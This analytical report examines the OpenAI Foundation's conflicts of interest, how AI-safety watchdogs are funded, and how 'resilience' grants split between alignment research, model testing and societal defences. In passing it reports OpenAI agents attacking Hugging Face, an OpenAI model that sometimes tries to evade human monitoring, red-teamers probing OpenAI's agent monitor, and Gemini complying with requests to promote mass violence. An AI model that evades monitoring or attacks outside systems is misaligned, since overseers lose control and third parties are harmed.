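Catherine Bracy, who runs the nonprofit TechEquity, told Vox that "they're never going to make a decision that is bad for the company". "Never" is probably too strong, since Kolter testified that his safety committee had formally asked for two delays. But outsiders don't know whether either delay hurt OpenAI, so his testimony is weak evidence of what the committee would do with $14 billion at stake.

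The nonprofit's board made a very costly decision when it removed Altman in November 2023, but it could not keep him out. In the interview *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*, Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law, points out that the employees who wanted him back all had a financial interest in the for-profit. OpenAI had also moved the nonprofit's staff into the business, which left few people to defend the charity's interests. Many employees may have liked Altman or distrusted a board that explained its decision badly. Still, a board that wants to restrain OpenAI has to reckon with thousands of people whose savings depend on the share price.

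The standard for judging the board has also become vaguer. OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement on its 2024 tax return, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*. The change matters less than the headline suggests, because California and Delaware had obtained safety terms more specific than that word a month before the return came out in November 2025.

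Denmark has the longest record of charities that control large companies. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen and colleagues, 2018) compared foundation-owned Danish companies with other Danish companies. The foundations kept their stakes for longer and changed managers less often, and their companies borrowed less and survived longer. This is good evidence that a foundation can be a patient owner. But the study didn't measure the companies' effects on the public, so it doesn't show that a foundation will hold back a profitable product that harms other people.

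An earlier study, *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, bears more directly on OpenAI's shared boards. Hansmann and Thomsen examined 113 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008 and found that companies tended to be more profitable when their managers and directors were more separate from the foundation's. The study can't prove that separation caused the higher profits, but it weakens the argument that a foundation needs the same people on both boards to run a business well.

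The Novo Nordisk Foundation is the closest match to OpenAI's, with about 28% of its company's shares and 77% of the votes. In October 2025, after the shares had lost more than half their value, the foundation pushed out the drug company's chair and six other directors. So a foundation with most of its wealth in one company can overrule that company's board. But the foundation acted to improve sales, which also protected its own wealth. A foundation would find it harder to overrule the board if doing so meant giving up sales.

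The dispute also left Lars Rebien Sørensen chairing both the foundation and the company. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported two months later that critics of OpenAI were still citing Novo Nordisk's foundation as an example of one with a fully independent board. The brewer Carlsberg is a better example for them. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters chooses the directors of Carlsberg's controlling foundation from among the academy's members, so neither the brewery nor the sitting directors can pick who joins, whereas OpenAI's Foundation directors appear to choose one another. Carlsberg's separation is still incomplete, because some of its foundation's directors have also sat on the brewery's board.

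### Which grantees the Foundation chooses

Medicine has the best evidence on what happens when a company pays for research on its own products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared manufacturers' drug and device studies with studies that had other funding. The manufacturers' studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The usual checks of study quality didn't explain the difference.

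*Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles* (Lesser et al., 2007) found a wider gap in 111 articles on soft drinks, juice and milk that disclosed their funding. Articles funded only by industry had about 7.6 times the odds of a favourable conclusion compared with those that had no industry funding, though the sample was small and the true figure could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 46. None of the experiments funded only by industry reached an unfavourable conclusion about the product, compared with 37% of those with no industry funding.

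Companies may mainly fund tests they expect their products to pass, so the money doesn't necessarily change the findings. Manufacturers also often design their own trials and control the data, which a university with a Foundation grant presumably wouldn't allow. I expect a weaker effect on the Foundation's grantees, if only because the funder is one step further from the work.

A funder can also shape research by choosing the questions, even if it never touches the results. *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri et al., 2018) reviewed 36 studies and found that companies tend to favour research on things they can sell. The Foundation could likewise fund honest and useful work that never examines OpenAI. For example, it could fund the screening of sewage for new viruses, which is unlikely to embarrass the company, but not a study of whether ChatGPT harms teenagers,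 which might.

The resilience programme's stated plans include the riskier kind of grant. Zaremba wrote that AI safety needs "independent institutions to evaluate model safety", and he listed independent research on young people among his four priorities. That research would test the Foundation, because plaintiffs suing OpenAI for alleged wrongful death and psychological manipulation could use any damaging findings.

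But Zaremba also told Heath that "there is no way to align fire" and that people need to be resilient to the outcomes. A funder who thinks this way can find plenty of worthwhile projects that help society adapt to AI without challenging the companies that build it. Some critics have already called OpenAI's $2 million programme for research on AI's harms "grantwashing", according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. They feared that small grants would give researchers a conflict of interest while the largest risks went unstudied.

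Grants for research that produces unwelcome findings don't have to be large. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes a $500,000 grant to FAR.AI, a research group that had found that Google's Gemini would comply with requests to talk users into endorsing mass violence. After FAR.AI disclosed this, Google built its own tests and cut Gemini's compliance rate by more than 50 percentage points. The grant funds later evaluations rather than the original finding, and this account comes from the funder, but the grant is still a useful model for the Foundation. The Foundation would show independence if it paid a group to test OpenAI's models, let the group publish without the company's approval, and renewed the grant after a damaging result.

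### Whether grantees speak up

PICO California, a network of faith and community groups, received $450,000 from the Foundation and stayed in Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition that criticises the Foundation. PICO's director, Joseph Tomás McKellar, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the grant came with no limits on advocacy beyond those that apply to every charity. He also planned to keep pressing the Foundation to give more. Staying in the coalition was riskier than asking for more money, which is a fairly safe kind of criticism.

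One grantee's behavior doesn't show how the hundreds of others behave. A grantee's silence is also hard to interpret, because a food bank that has never commented on AI companies would probably have stayed quiet without a grant.

Local newsrooms are a better group to watch, since reporting on companies is part of their job. Several received grants from the OpenAI Foundation in October 2026, as did the Colorado News Collaborative, which connects 200 news organisations. The grants are unrestricted, and recipients don't have to use OpenAI's products. These terms remove the most obvious means of control, but an editor who hopes for a second grant may still hesitate to run a hostile story. Newsrooms should at least disclose the grants whenever they cover OpenAI, as Vox disclosed its parent company's partnership with OpenAI in the article that quoted Bracy.

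Critics of OpenAI also risk being drawn into its legal disputes. During the Musk lawsuit, OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence, to several nonprofits, including the San Francisco Foundation, a member of the coalition. It wanted their internal messages about organising and funding, and was looking for links to Musk. His involvement could have been relevant to the case, but a small charity that receives a subpoena has to find a lawyer and either hand over private messages or contest the demand. Robert Ross, who had served on OpenAI's advisory commission, called the subpoenas "distressing".

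### Safety groups that refuse company money, and one that charges for its work

METR, a nonprofit that assesses whether AI developers could lose control of their systems, takes no funding from AI companies. It also can't accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. Its founder, Barnes, had earlier written in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from lab employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as those gifts made up less than half of its funding.

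The stricter rule hasn't left METR short of money. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, whose money doesn't come from AI. A lesser-known group might not find such donors.

METR still depends on the companies for access. They let it use their models for free, and it needs their permission to inspect their internal systems. In October 2026 it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents and found new weaknesses. METR had done similar work at Anthropic in March. Both companies gave access to people who were likely to find faults, but either could refuse next time.

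Apollo Research's *Our norms* sets out nearly the opposite policy. Apollo, which also tests AI models, generally asks the companies it works for to pay a fair market price. It refuses payment that depends on the result, turns down other grants and investments from companies it evaluates, and keeps staff off evaluations of companies in which they have a financial interest. Company auditors work on similar terms, and Apollo, like them, has a reason to please customers who might hire it again. METR's rule protects better against a funder's influence, but under Apollo's, rich companies pay for their own inspections and charitable money can go elsewhere.

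Read literally, METR's rule might allow a grant from the OpenAI Foundation, which is neither, strictly, an AI company nor an employee of one. Accepting one would be a mistake while nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also run OpenAI.

### Safety money from Anthropic's shareholders

Anthropic's donors have the same conflict. A 5% fall from the 23 November share price would cut the value of the shares its founders have pledged by about $6 billion, and of those they plan to keep by $1.5 billion. A founder who funds research into whether Claude is dangerous risks lowering the value of both holdings.

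Donors with Anthropic shares could also be too keen to fund criticism of its rivals. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving funds Redwood, and that OpenAI brought Redwood in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Coefficient's main backers are Moskovitz and Tuna, who moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit. Nothing suggests the link affected Redwood's findings, and OpenAI chose the investigators. But an Anthropic employee who keeps her shares and funds an investigation of OpenAI could gain from a harsh report, so she should disclose her holding, just as a donor with OpenAI shares should.

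Evaluators can own shares too. Barnes held OpenAI equity that the company wouldn't let her donate, and she could sell it only when OpenAI allowed. In September 2021 she made a legally binding pledge to give away 80% of it. Anthropic's founders pledged the same percentage, but their pledge is revocable. Barnes's pledge reduced what she could personally gain from OpenAI's success, but the charities she chose would still have benefited from a higher share price, so selling the shares was the more complete fix.

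Once a donor-advised fund's sponsor has sold the shares an Anthropic employee donated, the money no longer depends on Anthropic's share price. This is one advantage such gifts have over the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI. The donor may still work at Anthropic and own other shares, but her fund won't shrink if a grantee embarrasses the company.

Anthropic's own corporate giving is less independent than the Foundation's community grants. Gamboa (2026) reports in *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* that the company is spending $150 million to place 1,000 people trained in Claude at nonprofits, which also get free credits to use it. This may help the nonprofits a great deal, but it also makes them users of the donor's product. Daniela Amodei told Gamboa that Anthropic runs its research and business teams separately and wants to be open when research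 finds that "AI is doing bad things". Evidence that Claude in particular was unsafe would test that openness more than general warnings about AI, which do the company little harm and may even help its reputation for caution.

Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both companies list their shares. Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on AI companies' valuations. METR's donor list shows that this isn't yet true of every watchdog. But if AI shares crashed, many safety groups could lose funding just as the companies were looking to cut costs.

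### What would reduce the conflict

California dealt with a similar problem in the 1990s, when nonprofit health insurers became for-profit companies. Blue Cross of California moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, in 1993 and sold about a fifth of it to the public. The state at first allowed this without requiring any money for charity, then changed its position under pressure from consumer groups and legislators.

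The 1996 conversion gave more than $3 billion to two new foundations. One of them, the California HealthCare Foundation, received WellPoint stock on the condition that it gradually sell the shares and pass 80% of the proceeds to the other, the California Endowment. Neither foundation ran WellPoint. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that conversions like this one established independent governance as a core principle, and that OpenAI's recapitalization had abandoned it.

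The insurers' foundations gained their independence by giving up control. A charity that can stop an unsafe AI model would lose more than it gained by doing the same. OpenAI's share structure avoids this problem because it lets the Foundation sell its ordinary shares and still appoint the company's directors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust already has power over the company's board and holds no shares whose value it might want to protect.

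The Foundation should diversify, but its stake is so large that selling shares is unlikely to remove the conflict this decade. To limit its loss from a 5% fall in the share price to $1 billion, it would have to cut its holding from about $275 billion to $20 billion. After an IPO, at the roughly $12.5 billion a quarter that Rule 144 allows, that would take about five years at constant prices. Selling only the $25 billion it needs for grants would reduce the loss from a 5% fall from $13.75 billion to $12.5 billion.

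Separate boards would help sooner and cost almost nothing. The Foundation would still own the same assets, but its directors would no longer have to defend decisions they had made at the company.

Pooled funds mix a company's money with other donors' and let somebody else pick the recipients. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave money to the Alignment Project, a research fund, in February 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, set up the fund and put its total at £27 million, so OpenAI supplied roughly a fifth. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes its contribution as support for work outside the leading AI companies. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also contribute. With several rival companies in the pool, a researcher has less reason to fear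 any one of them, but she might still hesitate to criticise the whole industry.

An intermediary also has to last. In 2024 OpenAI's nonprofit gave $1 million to the AI Safety Fund, which the Meridian Institute managed for four AI companies and several philanthropies. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was winding down. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, now announces the grants (*Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*).

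A permanent endowment would avoid both weaknesses. The Foundation could give $1 billion of shares, less than 0.4% of its stake, to a new charity that pays for independent tests of AI models, including OpenAI's. The charity would sell the shares as soon as it could, and an outside body would choose its trustees, as the Danish academy does for Carlsberg's foundation. It could spend 5% of the endowment, or $50 million, a year without asking OpenAI for another grant. Its testers would still need access to the models, so OpenAI Group should promise that access in writing when the Foundation hands over the shares.

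## What counts as AI resilience and how much of it is alignment research

The OpenAI Foundation counts both independent testing of AI models and alignment research as parts of AI resilience. Zaremba, who runs the programme, defined resilience in his June 2026 essay as "the ecosystem approach required to mitigate the risks of AI", so that society can get the most out of the technology. Almost anything that makes AI less harmful would fit this definition, so it is hard to tell from the programme's name what the money buys.

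### Fire, electricity and the four areas

Zaremba compared AI with fire and electricity. Fires burned down cities until people developed fire-resistant materials, hydrants, professional fire departments and building codes. Electricity killed workers and bystanders in the years after Edison's Pearl Street power station opened in Manhattan in 1882. Insulated wires, circuit breakers, a national code and independent testers such as Underwriters Laboratories made it safe. He argued that AI needs similar layers of protection, but that society has only years to build them rather than decades or millennia.

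He wrote that the early OpenAI team believed AI would benefit society mainly if researchers solved the technical alignment problem. He still called alignment critical, but "only one part of the puzzle".

Engineers made the electrical system itself safer with insulation and breakers, which is fairly close to aligning it. The history of electricity therefore supports alignment research more than Zaremba suggested when he told Heath that electricity, like fire, can't be aligned. Heath took the word "resilience" as a sign that OpenAI is comfortable presenting AI's advance as inevitable, something people will have to withstand.

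The essay named four areas for the first grants:

- Biosecurity. The money would make it harder for attackers to get the expertise, equipment and materials for a biological weapon. It would also pay for early detection of outbreaks, protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medical countermeasures. Zaremba wants defences that work against any germ, since AI could help attackers make many different ones.
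- Cybersecurity. Large companies can pay to protect themselves, so most of the help would go to important organisations that can't. Some would go on preparing for new security problems that artificial general intelligence might bring.
- AI model safety. This covers independent organisations that evaluate models, public infrastructure for checking that models are safe in real use, and alignment research.
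- Young people. The first grants would pay for independent research on how AI affects their learning, development and relationships, to guide product designers, schools and families.

The list of resilience areas has grown each time it has been described. Taylor named only three in March, and cybersecurity wasn't one of them. An OpenAI Foundation job advert online in August, for a *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, adds a fifth area to the resilience team's work, "the future of the economy". Zaremba had described that as a separate programme. According to the advert, the team helps society "absorb, adapt to, and benefit from" more capable AI. Under that wording, a grant that only taught people to use ChatGPT could count as resilience.

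### Where the idea comes from

Others had argued for resilience before the Foundation adopted it. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued for speeding up technologies that favour defenders over attackers in fields such as biology and computer security.

Bernardi, Mukobi, Greaves and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into a research framework in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They started from the problem that controlling which AI systems exist gets harder as more developers can build them. They defined adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability that has already spread to a given extent, and divided adaptive measures into those that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy it afterwards. For a hospital worried about AI-assisted hacking, the threat of prosecution might deter some attackers,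 patched software would block others, and backups would restore the records if an attack succeeded. The paper presents adaptation as a complement to shaping AI systems themselves. One of its authors, Lennart Heim, is now the Foundation's director of AI resources.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, pointed out in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that there is usually a gap between when a leading developer first reaches a dangerous capability and when almost anyone can have it. She called this gap an adaptation buffer and argued that society should use it to prepare.

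Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) gave resilience a bigger role in *AI as Normal Technology*. They argued that the main defences against misuse must be outside the model, because a request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or fraud. But they expected AI to change the economy over decades, which would give institutions time to adjust. Zaremba recommends much the same policy while expecting AI to move at unprecedented speed, which makes his version harder to defend.

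By February 2026 the idea was mainstream enough that the second *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, discussed societal resilience as another layer of protection if safeguards on models fail. Most of this work consists of arguments and frameworks, and it doesn't give funders an estimate of how much harm a million dollars spent on resilience would prevent.

### How to sort a grant

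Someone who wants to know what a resilience grant pays for can go through these steps:

1. Ignore the grant's title and programme, and write down what the grantee will have made or found out if the work succeeds.
2. If the result would change how an AI model behaves, the grant changes the model. Alignment research goes here.
3. If the result would measure a model's behaviour but leave it as it is, the grant tests the model.
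4. If the result would help people prevent or survive an attack even when nobody can alter the model, the grant protects society. Vaccines and patched software are examples.
5. If the result would help people cope with lost jobs, changes in schooling or similar upheaval, the grant eases economic and social effects.
6. If the work does more than one of these things, split the grant by its budget. Without a budget, give a range.

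Suppose a university gets $2 million for work on deceptive models and plans to spend $1.5 million on new training methods and $500,000 on a public test. Even if the whole grant is described as testing in the press release, the work on training methods is alignment research and makes up three-quarters of the grant.

It is hard to say whether interpretability and AI control count as alignment research. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, either to correct the model or just to inspect it. AI control means monitoring and restricting a model so that it can't do much damage even if it is misaligned, but it doesn't fix the misalignment. A strict count of alignment research would leave out control and include interpretability only when the aim is to correct models, while a broad count would include both fields in full.

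The Foundation's job advert puts independent testing, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults), interpretability, alignment and control under one heading, "AI model safety". So even if the Foundation published a total for model safety, outsiders couldn't work out how much went to alignment.

### What the Foundation's grants pay for

Only one named recipient clearly fits the resilience programme. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, listed the Foundation among its funders when it launched a Youth AI Safety Institute on 5 May, but did not state the amount. The institute will test the AI products children use most and publish the results, much as crash-test programmes do for cars. It will also write evaluations that developers can run on their own models, study young people's wellbeing and run public education campaigns.

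The other resilience grants make up the June package of more than $130 million. Zaremba promised details "soon", but the Foundation does not appear to have published a list of recipients by early December. Some recipients may have announced their grants themselves.

The Foundation has been more open about its other programmes. It named all 163 community grantees in October. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026), published a few weeks earlier, announced more than $125 million in grants for scientific datasets and named example projects. With those grants, the identifiable total towards the $25 billion is about $355 million, if the June resilience grants went through.

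The nonprofit's 2024 grants, made before the resilience programme, are a useful comparison. Kindora's *Apply for Support for Community-Led Hackathons* lists them by recipient and purpose. It labels them 2025, but they add up to the total on the 2024 tax return.

| Grants | Amount | Purpose | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024: 14 grants to 12 universities and the research group EleutherAI, led by $950,000 each for Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon | $4.93 million | "Superalignment" research | Changes the model |
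| 2024: AI Safety Fund ($1 million) and Center for AI Safety ($333,333) | $1.33 million | AI safety research and evaluation | Changes or tests the model |
| 2024: six other grants | $1.35 million | Economic opportunity, schools, farming and similar uses of AI | Mostly eases economic and social effects |
| May 2026: Common Sense Media | Not published | Testing and standards for children's AI, research on wellbeing | Mostly tests the model |
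| June 2026: recipients not named | Over $130 million | The four resilience areas | Unknown |

In 2024, alignment research received 65% of the nonprofit's grant money on a strict count and up to 82% on a broad one. Its share was close to zero in 2025 because nearly all of that year's money went to community groups.

Outsiders can only estimate how much of the $130 million would go to alignment research. If the money were split evenly between the four areas, and model safety's quarter were split evenly between testing, standards and research (the three kinds of work Taylor listed in March), alignment would receive about 8%, or $11 million. If model safety got only a tenth of the money and alignment a fifth of that, alignment would receive 2%, or $2.6 million. If both fractions were a half, it would receive 25%, or about $33 million.

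The true share could lie outside that range, since a single large grant could change it substantially. The limited evidence suggests it is in the lower half. The one known recipient does testing, and the Foundation was still advertising for a "founding grantmaker" for model safety in the summer, when it was close to approving the $130 million. That person will investigate possible grants and make recommendations to the board.

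Alignment's share has probably fallen a lot since 2024, even though its funding may have doubled. If the Foundation also counted its jobs programme as resilience, which the advert might allow, the $11 million would be about 3% of the combined $380 million.

### What OpenAI pays for itself

OpenAI the company has made its own safety and resilience commitments, and none of them counts towards the Foundation's $25 billion. The company's and the Foundation's commitments are easy to confuse, particularly because each organisation has announced a figure of $1 billion.

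| Commitment in 2026 | What OpenAI supplies | Type |
|---|---|---|
| February: the Alignment Project | $7.5 million | Changes the model |
| May: Rosalind Biodefense | Free access to a life sciences model, with no total given | Protects society |
| August: 14 policy grants | $1 million, plus up to $1 million of credits for using its models | Mostly eases economic and social effects |
| September: Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | $1 billion of subsidised tools, training and support | Protects society |
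| October: UK biosecurity lab | With Anthropic, up to £200 million of credits and model access | Protects society |

The $7.5 million is the only one of these sums that clearly pays for alignment research. The Alignment Project usually gives each team between £50,000 and £1 million, so OpenAI's contribution of about £5.6 million could support from about six projects to more than a hundred. The fund covers subjects including game theory, cryptography and cognitive science. In its announcement, OpenAI argued that AI companies are best placed to do alignment research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders can explore ideas that don't fit any company's plans. Those ideas would matter most if the companies' current methods stopped working on more capable systems.

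More than 400 people and organisations applied for the policy grants, which OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes one by one. The 14 winners share $1 million in cash, about $71,000 each on average, for six months' work. OpenAI filed nine under economic opportunity. They include studies of taxation, employee benefits and state energy policy, and a test of AI for organising patients' records in Brazil's public hospitals. It filed the other five under resilience:

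- The Institute for Security and Technology will define warning signs of AI systems that improve themselves out of control, and work out how companies and governments should respond.
- The Nuclear Threat Initiative will study how countries can legally share information about AI-related biological risks.
- The Council on Strategic Risks will train national security staff in AI safety.
- Nanyang Technological University in Singapore will use financial transaction data to simulate how households respond to government payments.
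- Yonsei University will use AI to assess how well South Korea's parliament oversees the government.

None of these is alignment research, though the first comes closest. The last two may be good projects, but they have little to do with surviving the dangers of advanced AI. A definition of resilience that included them would cover almost any study of government.

OpenAI's billion-dollar commitment consists largely of access to its own products. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026), OpenAI will subsidise its cybersecurity tools and provide training and technical support, with priority for water utilities, electric grid operators, state and local governments, community banks and nonprofits in the United States. A small water utility could benefit a lot, but the cost to OpenAI depends on how it prices the tools.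 If OpenAI gives away access priced at $1 million that costs $300,000 to provide, it gives up $300,000 plus whatever the utility would have paid anyway, and it may gain a customer when the subsidy ends.

OpenAI's biological defence work follows the same pattern. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* reports that the company covers access costs for selected developers of early warning systems, diagnostics and vaccines. Early partners include Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the vaccine initiative CEPI. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that the British government is putting £100 million into the new UK laboratory, while OpenAI and Anthropic are making their larger contribution in credits and model access rather than cash.

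Alignment research accounts for 88% of the $8.5 million that OpenAI has clearly promised in cash across these commitments. Its share drops below 1% if the cyberdefence programme is included at its advertised value. Totals are therefore hard to compare without knowing whether each is in cash or in credits.

### The case for spending most of the money on resilience

AI companies have a business reason to pay for alignment research, because a model that ignores its user's instructions is a bad product. Zaremba notes that they already invest substantial resources in model safety. Nobody makes much money from cleaning the air in schools or securing a small town's water supply, so charitable funding probably adds more there.

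Alignment also doesn't solve every problem. A model that does exactly what its user intends will help a user who intends harm, unless its developer has trained it to refuse. Even if OpenAI made the safest models, a less careful developer could release one that doesn't refuse. Defences against germs and hackers work no matter who built the model. Many would be useful even if the predictions about AI turned out to be wrong. Air filters, for example, also help against ordinary flu.

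Protective equipment and secure computer systems for a whole country are also expensive, while alignment research mainly needs skilled people and computing power. A sensible budget could give biosecurity ten times as much as alignment even if alignment matters just as much.

### The case against

The comparison with fire fails for a system that can plan, because a capable AI system pursuing the wrong goal might look for gaps in the defences people had built, which a fire can't do. Better security would have made it harder for OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face in July 2026, so resilience helps against systems of roughly today's ability. It would help much less against a system that was better at finding weaknesses than all the people and tools defending against it.

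People also learned to live with fire by surviving city fires and then writing better building codes. That method fails if the first serious mistake with a much more capable AI system is one people can't recover from. A funder who thinks this at all likely should pay to prevent the mistake, which means aligning the system or not building it yet.

AI companies' internal spending on alignment doesn't show that they have it under control. On the day OpenAI announced its cyberdefence programme, it also launched its Astra model, which it said can sometimes try to evade human monitoring. OpenAI also argued for the Alignment Project on the grounds that outsiders do useful research that companies tend not to do. So the companies' internal spending is a weak reason for a charity to neglect alignment research.

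The label's breadth is a separate problem, because a programme that covers pandemics, hacking, teenagers and perhaps the whole economy can spend its entire budget within its stated scope without funding any alignment research. Zaremba has called alignment central to the Foundation's work, but the Foundation has set no minimum for spending on it.

On balance, it is reasonable for defences to get most of the resilience money, because the case for them is strong on misuse and they can absorb far larger sums. But outside alignment research may still need more. When OpenAI joined the Alignment Project in February, it said its money would increase the number of "already-vetted, high-quality projects" the fund could support, so good proposals were waiting for money at the time. The Foundation could match the whole fund, a little over £27 million, with less than a third of its June resilience package,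 and it should do at least that before leaving alignment to other funders.

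## What the nonprofit commission and the People-First AI Fund show

The People-First AI Fund is the only OpenAI pledge that outsiders can trace from promise to final award. The idea came from an advisory commission that OpenAI set up while two attorneys general were reviewing its restructuring plans. OpenAI promised $50 million to community groups in July 2025, and its nonprofit had chosen recipients for all of it by spring 2026. The fund is 1/500 the size of the $25 billion commitment.

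### The advisers and the people they consulted

On 2 April 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that its board had told the company to bring together experts on the problems nonprofits face. The experts would report within 90 days, and the board would "consider" their views, which left it free to ignore them.

Two weeks later OpenAI (2025) named four advisers. Dolores Huerta co-founded the United Farm Workers union in 1962. Monica Lozano was a former publisher of *La Opinión*, the largest Spanish-language newspaper in the United States. Jack Oliver, a lawyer and investor, had co-chaired the anti-poverty group ONE. Robert Ross had run the California Endowment for more than two decades, and Daniel Zingale, who convened the advisers, had also worked there. The Blue Cross conversion had created the endowment, so both men knew how much a state could secure for charity in a deal like OpenAI's.

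Over three months the commission took written submissions, held seven listening sessions and heard from more than 500 people and 100 organisations. The OpenAI Nonprofit Commission (2025) says those organisations represent over 7 million Americans, though very few of those people can have been consulted directly. Most of the listed participants were Californian charities, unions, religious groups and public bodies. A few worked on advanced AI, including Christiano's Alignment Research Center.

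The advisers initiated every meeting and had free access to OpenAI's senior researchers. Newsday reported that they also avoided all contact with Altman to protect their independence. TechEquity, LatinoProsperity, the James Irvine Foundation and the San Francisco Foundation took part in the consultation, but six months later senior people from all four criticised the OpenAI Foundation in The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

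### What the commission recommended and what happened

The commission published its report on 17 July 2025. It made ten recommendations, many loosely worded and none with a dollar figure. One was an emergency fund for community groups that had lost other funding. The next day, OpenAI's *A $50 million fund to build with communities* promised the money. OpenAI had presumably settled on the amount before the report came out.

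In OpenAI's official reply, the board thanked the commission for its "valuable input" but didn't agree to adopt any recommendation. The table compares the main recommendations, and some of the detailed advice behind them, with the public record up to early December 2026.

| Recommendation | What happened | Followed? |
|---|---|---|
| A binding charter of mission and values | The Foundation doesn't appear to have published one | No sign of it |
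| A board whose first loyalty is to the nonprofit's mission, with strong conflict-of-interest rules | Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, and the conflict policies are unpublished | Partly |
| Guaranteed funding from the for-profit company | The Foundation has a large stake and free staff help, but no guaranteed cash | Partly |
| A fast emergency fund, designed with community groups | OpenAI launched the People-First AI Fund, apparently on rules it wrote itself | Mostly |
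| Investment in public understanding of AI | AI literacy was one of three focus areas in 2025, but not in 2026 | Partly |
| Long-term funding, based on trust | Grants are mostly unrestricted, but most of the 2026 grantees are new | Partly |
| Independent safety research and outside testing of AI systems | The resilience programme covers both, but most of its recipients are unknown | Unclear |
| Term limits for grantmaking staff, and a rule that a human must lead the nonprofit | The Foundation doesn't appear to have published either rule | No sign of it |
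| Regular public reporting and a lasting role for communities | The Foundation names its community grantees, but has no permanent advisory panel | Mostly not |

The commission also wanted the nonprofit to keep control of OpenAI, but the company had already agreed to that in May, so the report did not cause that decision.

OpenAI acted most readily on advice it could satisfy by making grants, and did much less about advice that would have given outsiders some power. The commission had anticipated this, writing of the emergency money that "this fund is not a substitute for the structural transformation this report calls for".

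The commission also wanted an independent report card after a year on how well OpenAI and its rivals were keeping their promises. None seems to have appeared by July 2026 or since. The commission had disbanded after delivering its report, so nobody was responsible for writing one.

### Who could apply and who got the money

Applications opened on 8 September 2025 and closed a month later. OpenAI's *A People-First AI Fund* (2025) limited applications to American public charities with yearly budgets below $10 million and gave preference to those with budgets above $500,000. Applicants had to work on AI literacy, economic opportunity or "community innovation", which meant involving local people in decisions about how to use AI. They didn't need to be using AI already. Charities that planned to pass the money on to others were ineligible. Two days after applications opened, OpenAI clarified that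 centres inside larger institutions were also ineligible.

The OpenAI Foundation counted nearly 3,000 applicants, of which about one in fourteen received grants. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) reports that outside advisers reviewed the applications and the board made the final decisions. Digital Watch's *People-First AI Fund awards support to 208 US nonprofits* describes a human review in several stages. The Foundation doesn't appear to have published the reviewers' names or scores.

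| | First open call | Grants chosen by the board | Second open call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | $40.5 million | $9.5 million | $50 million |
| Recipients | 208 | 6 | 163 |
| Average grant | About $195,000 | About $1.6 million | About $307,000 |
| Awards announced | 3 December 2025 | Spring 2026 | 1 October 2026 |
| Time from promise to award | Four and a half months | Eight to eleven months | Three and a half to six months |

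The last row gives ranges because the Foundation's announcement naming the six board-chosen recipients and promising the second $50 million is undated. It appeared some time between 24 March and 15 June 2026.

The Three Rivers Young People's Orchestras in Pittsburgh received $90,000 in the first round, a tenth of its yearly budget. It proposed to study an app that would match a conductor's comments to recordings of rehearsals. An average grant would have covered almost 40% of a year's spending for a charity at the bottom of the size range, so a group that size would badly want a second grant.

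The Foundation said it would pay the first round by the end of 2025, so a year later, few of those payments are probably still outstanding. There is less evidence about payments from the 2026 round.

The board followed different rules when it chose recipients itself. Five of its six grants went to health organisations, including Every Cure, which uses AI to look for new uses for existing drugs, and Dollar For, which helps patients get hospital bills forgiven. Another of the five, the Manton Center, couldn't have entered the open call because it is part of Boston Children's Hospital. The sixth grant went to the Lenfest Institute, which trains local journalists. The six recipients received nearly a fifth of the original fund without competing publicly for it, though all may be excellent choices.

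For the second open call, the Foundation shifted the focus to community services such as legal aid, arts and culture, and local journalism. According to OpenAI Foundation's *Committing to communities* (2026), it also made some community foundations and other groups that pass grants on eligible, as long as their operating budgets were under $15 million. This brought the fund closer to the commission's advice to work through trusted local organisations. Unlike the other grantees, these groups can't use the money however they like. Some of them may also have received larger grants, which would help explain the higher average.

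### Free to use any AI product, or none

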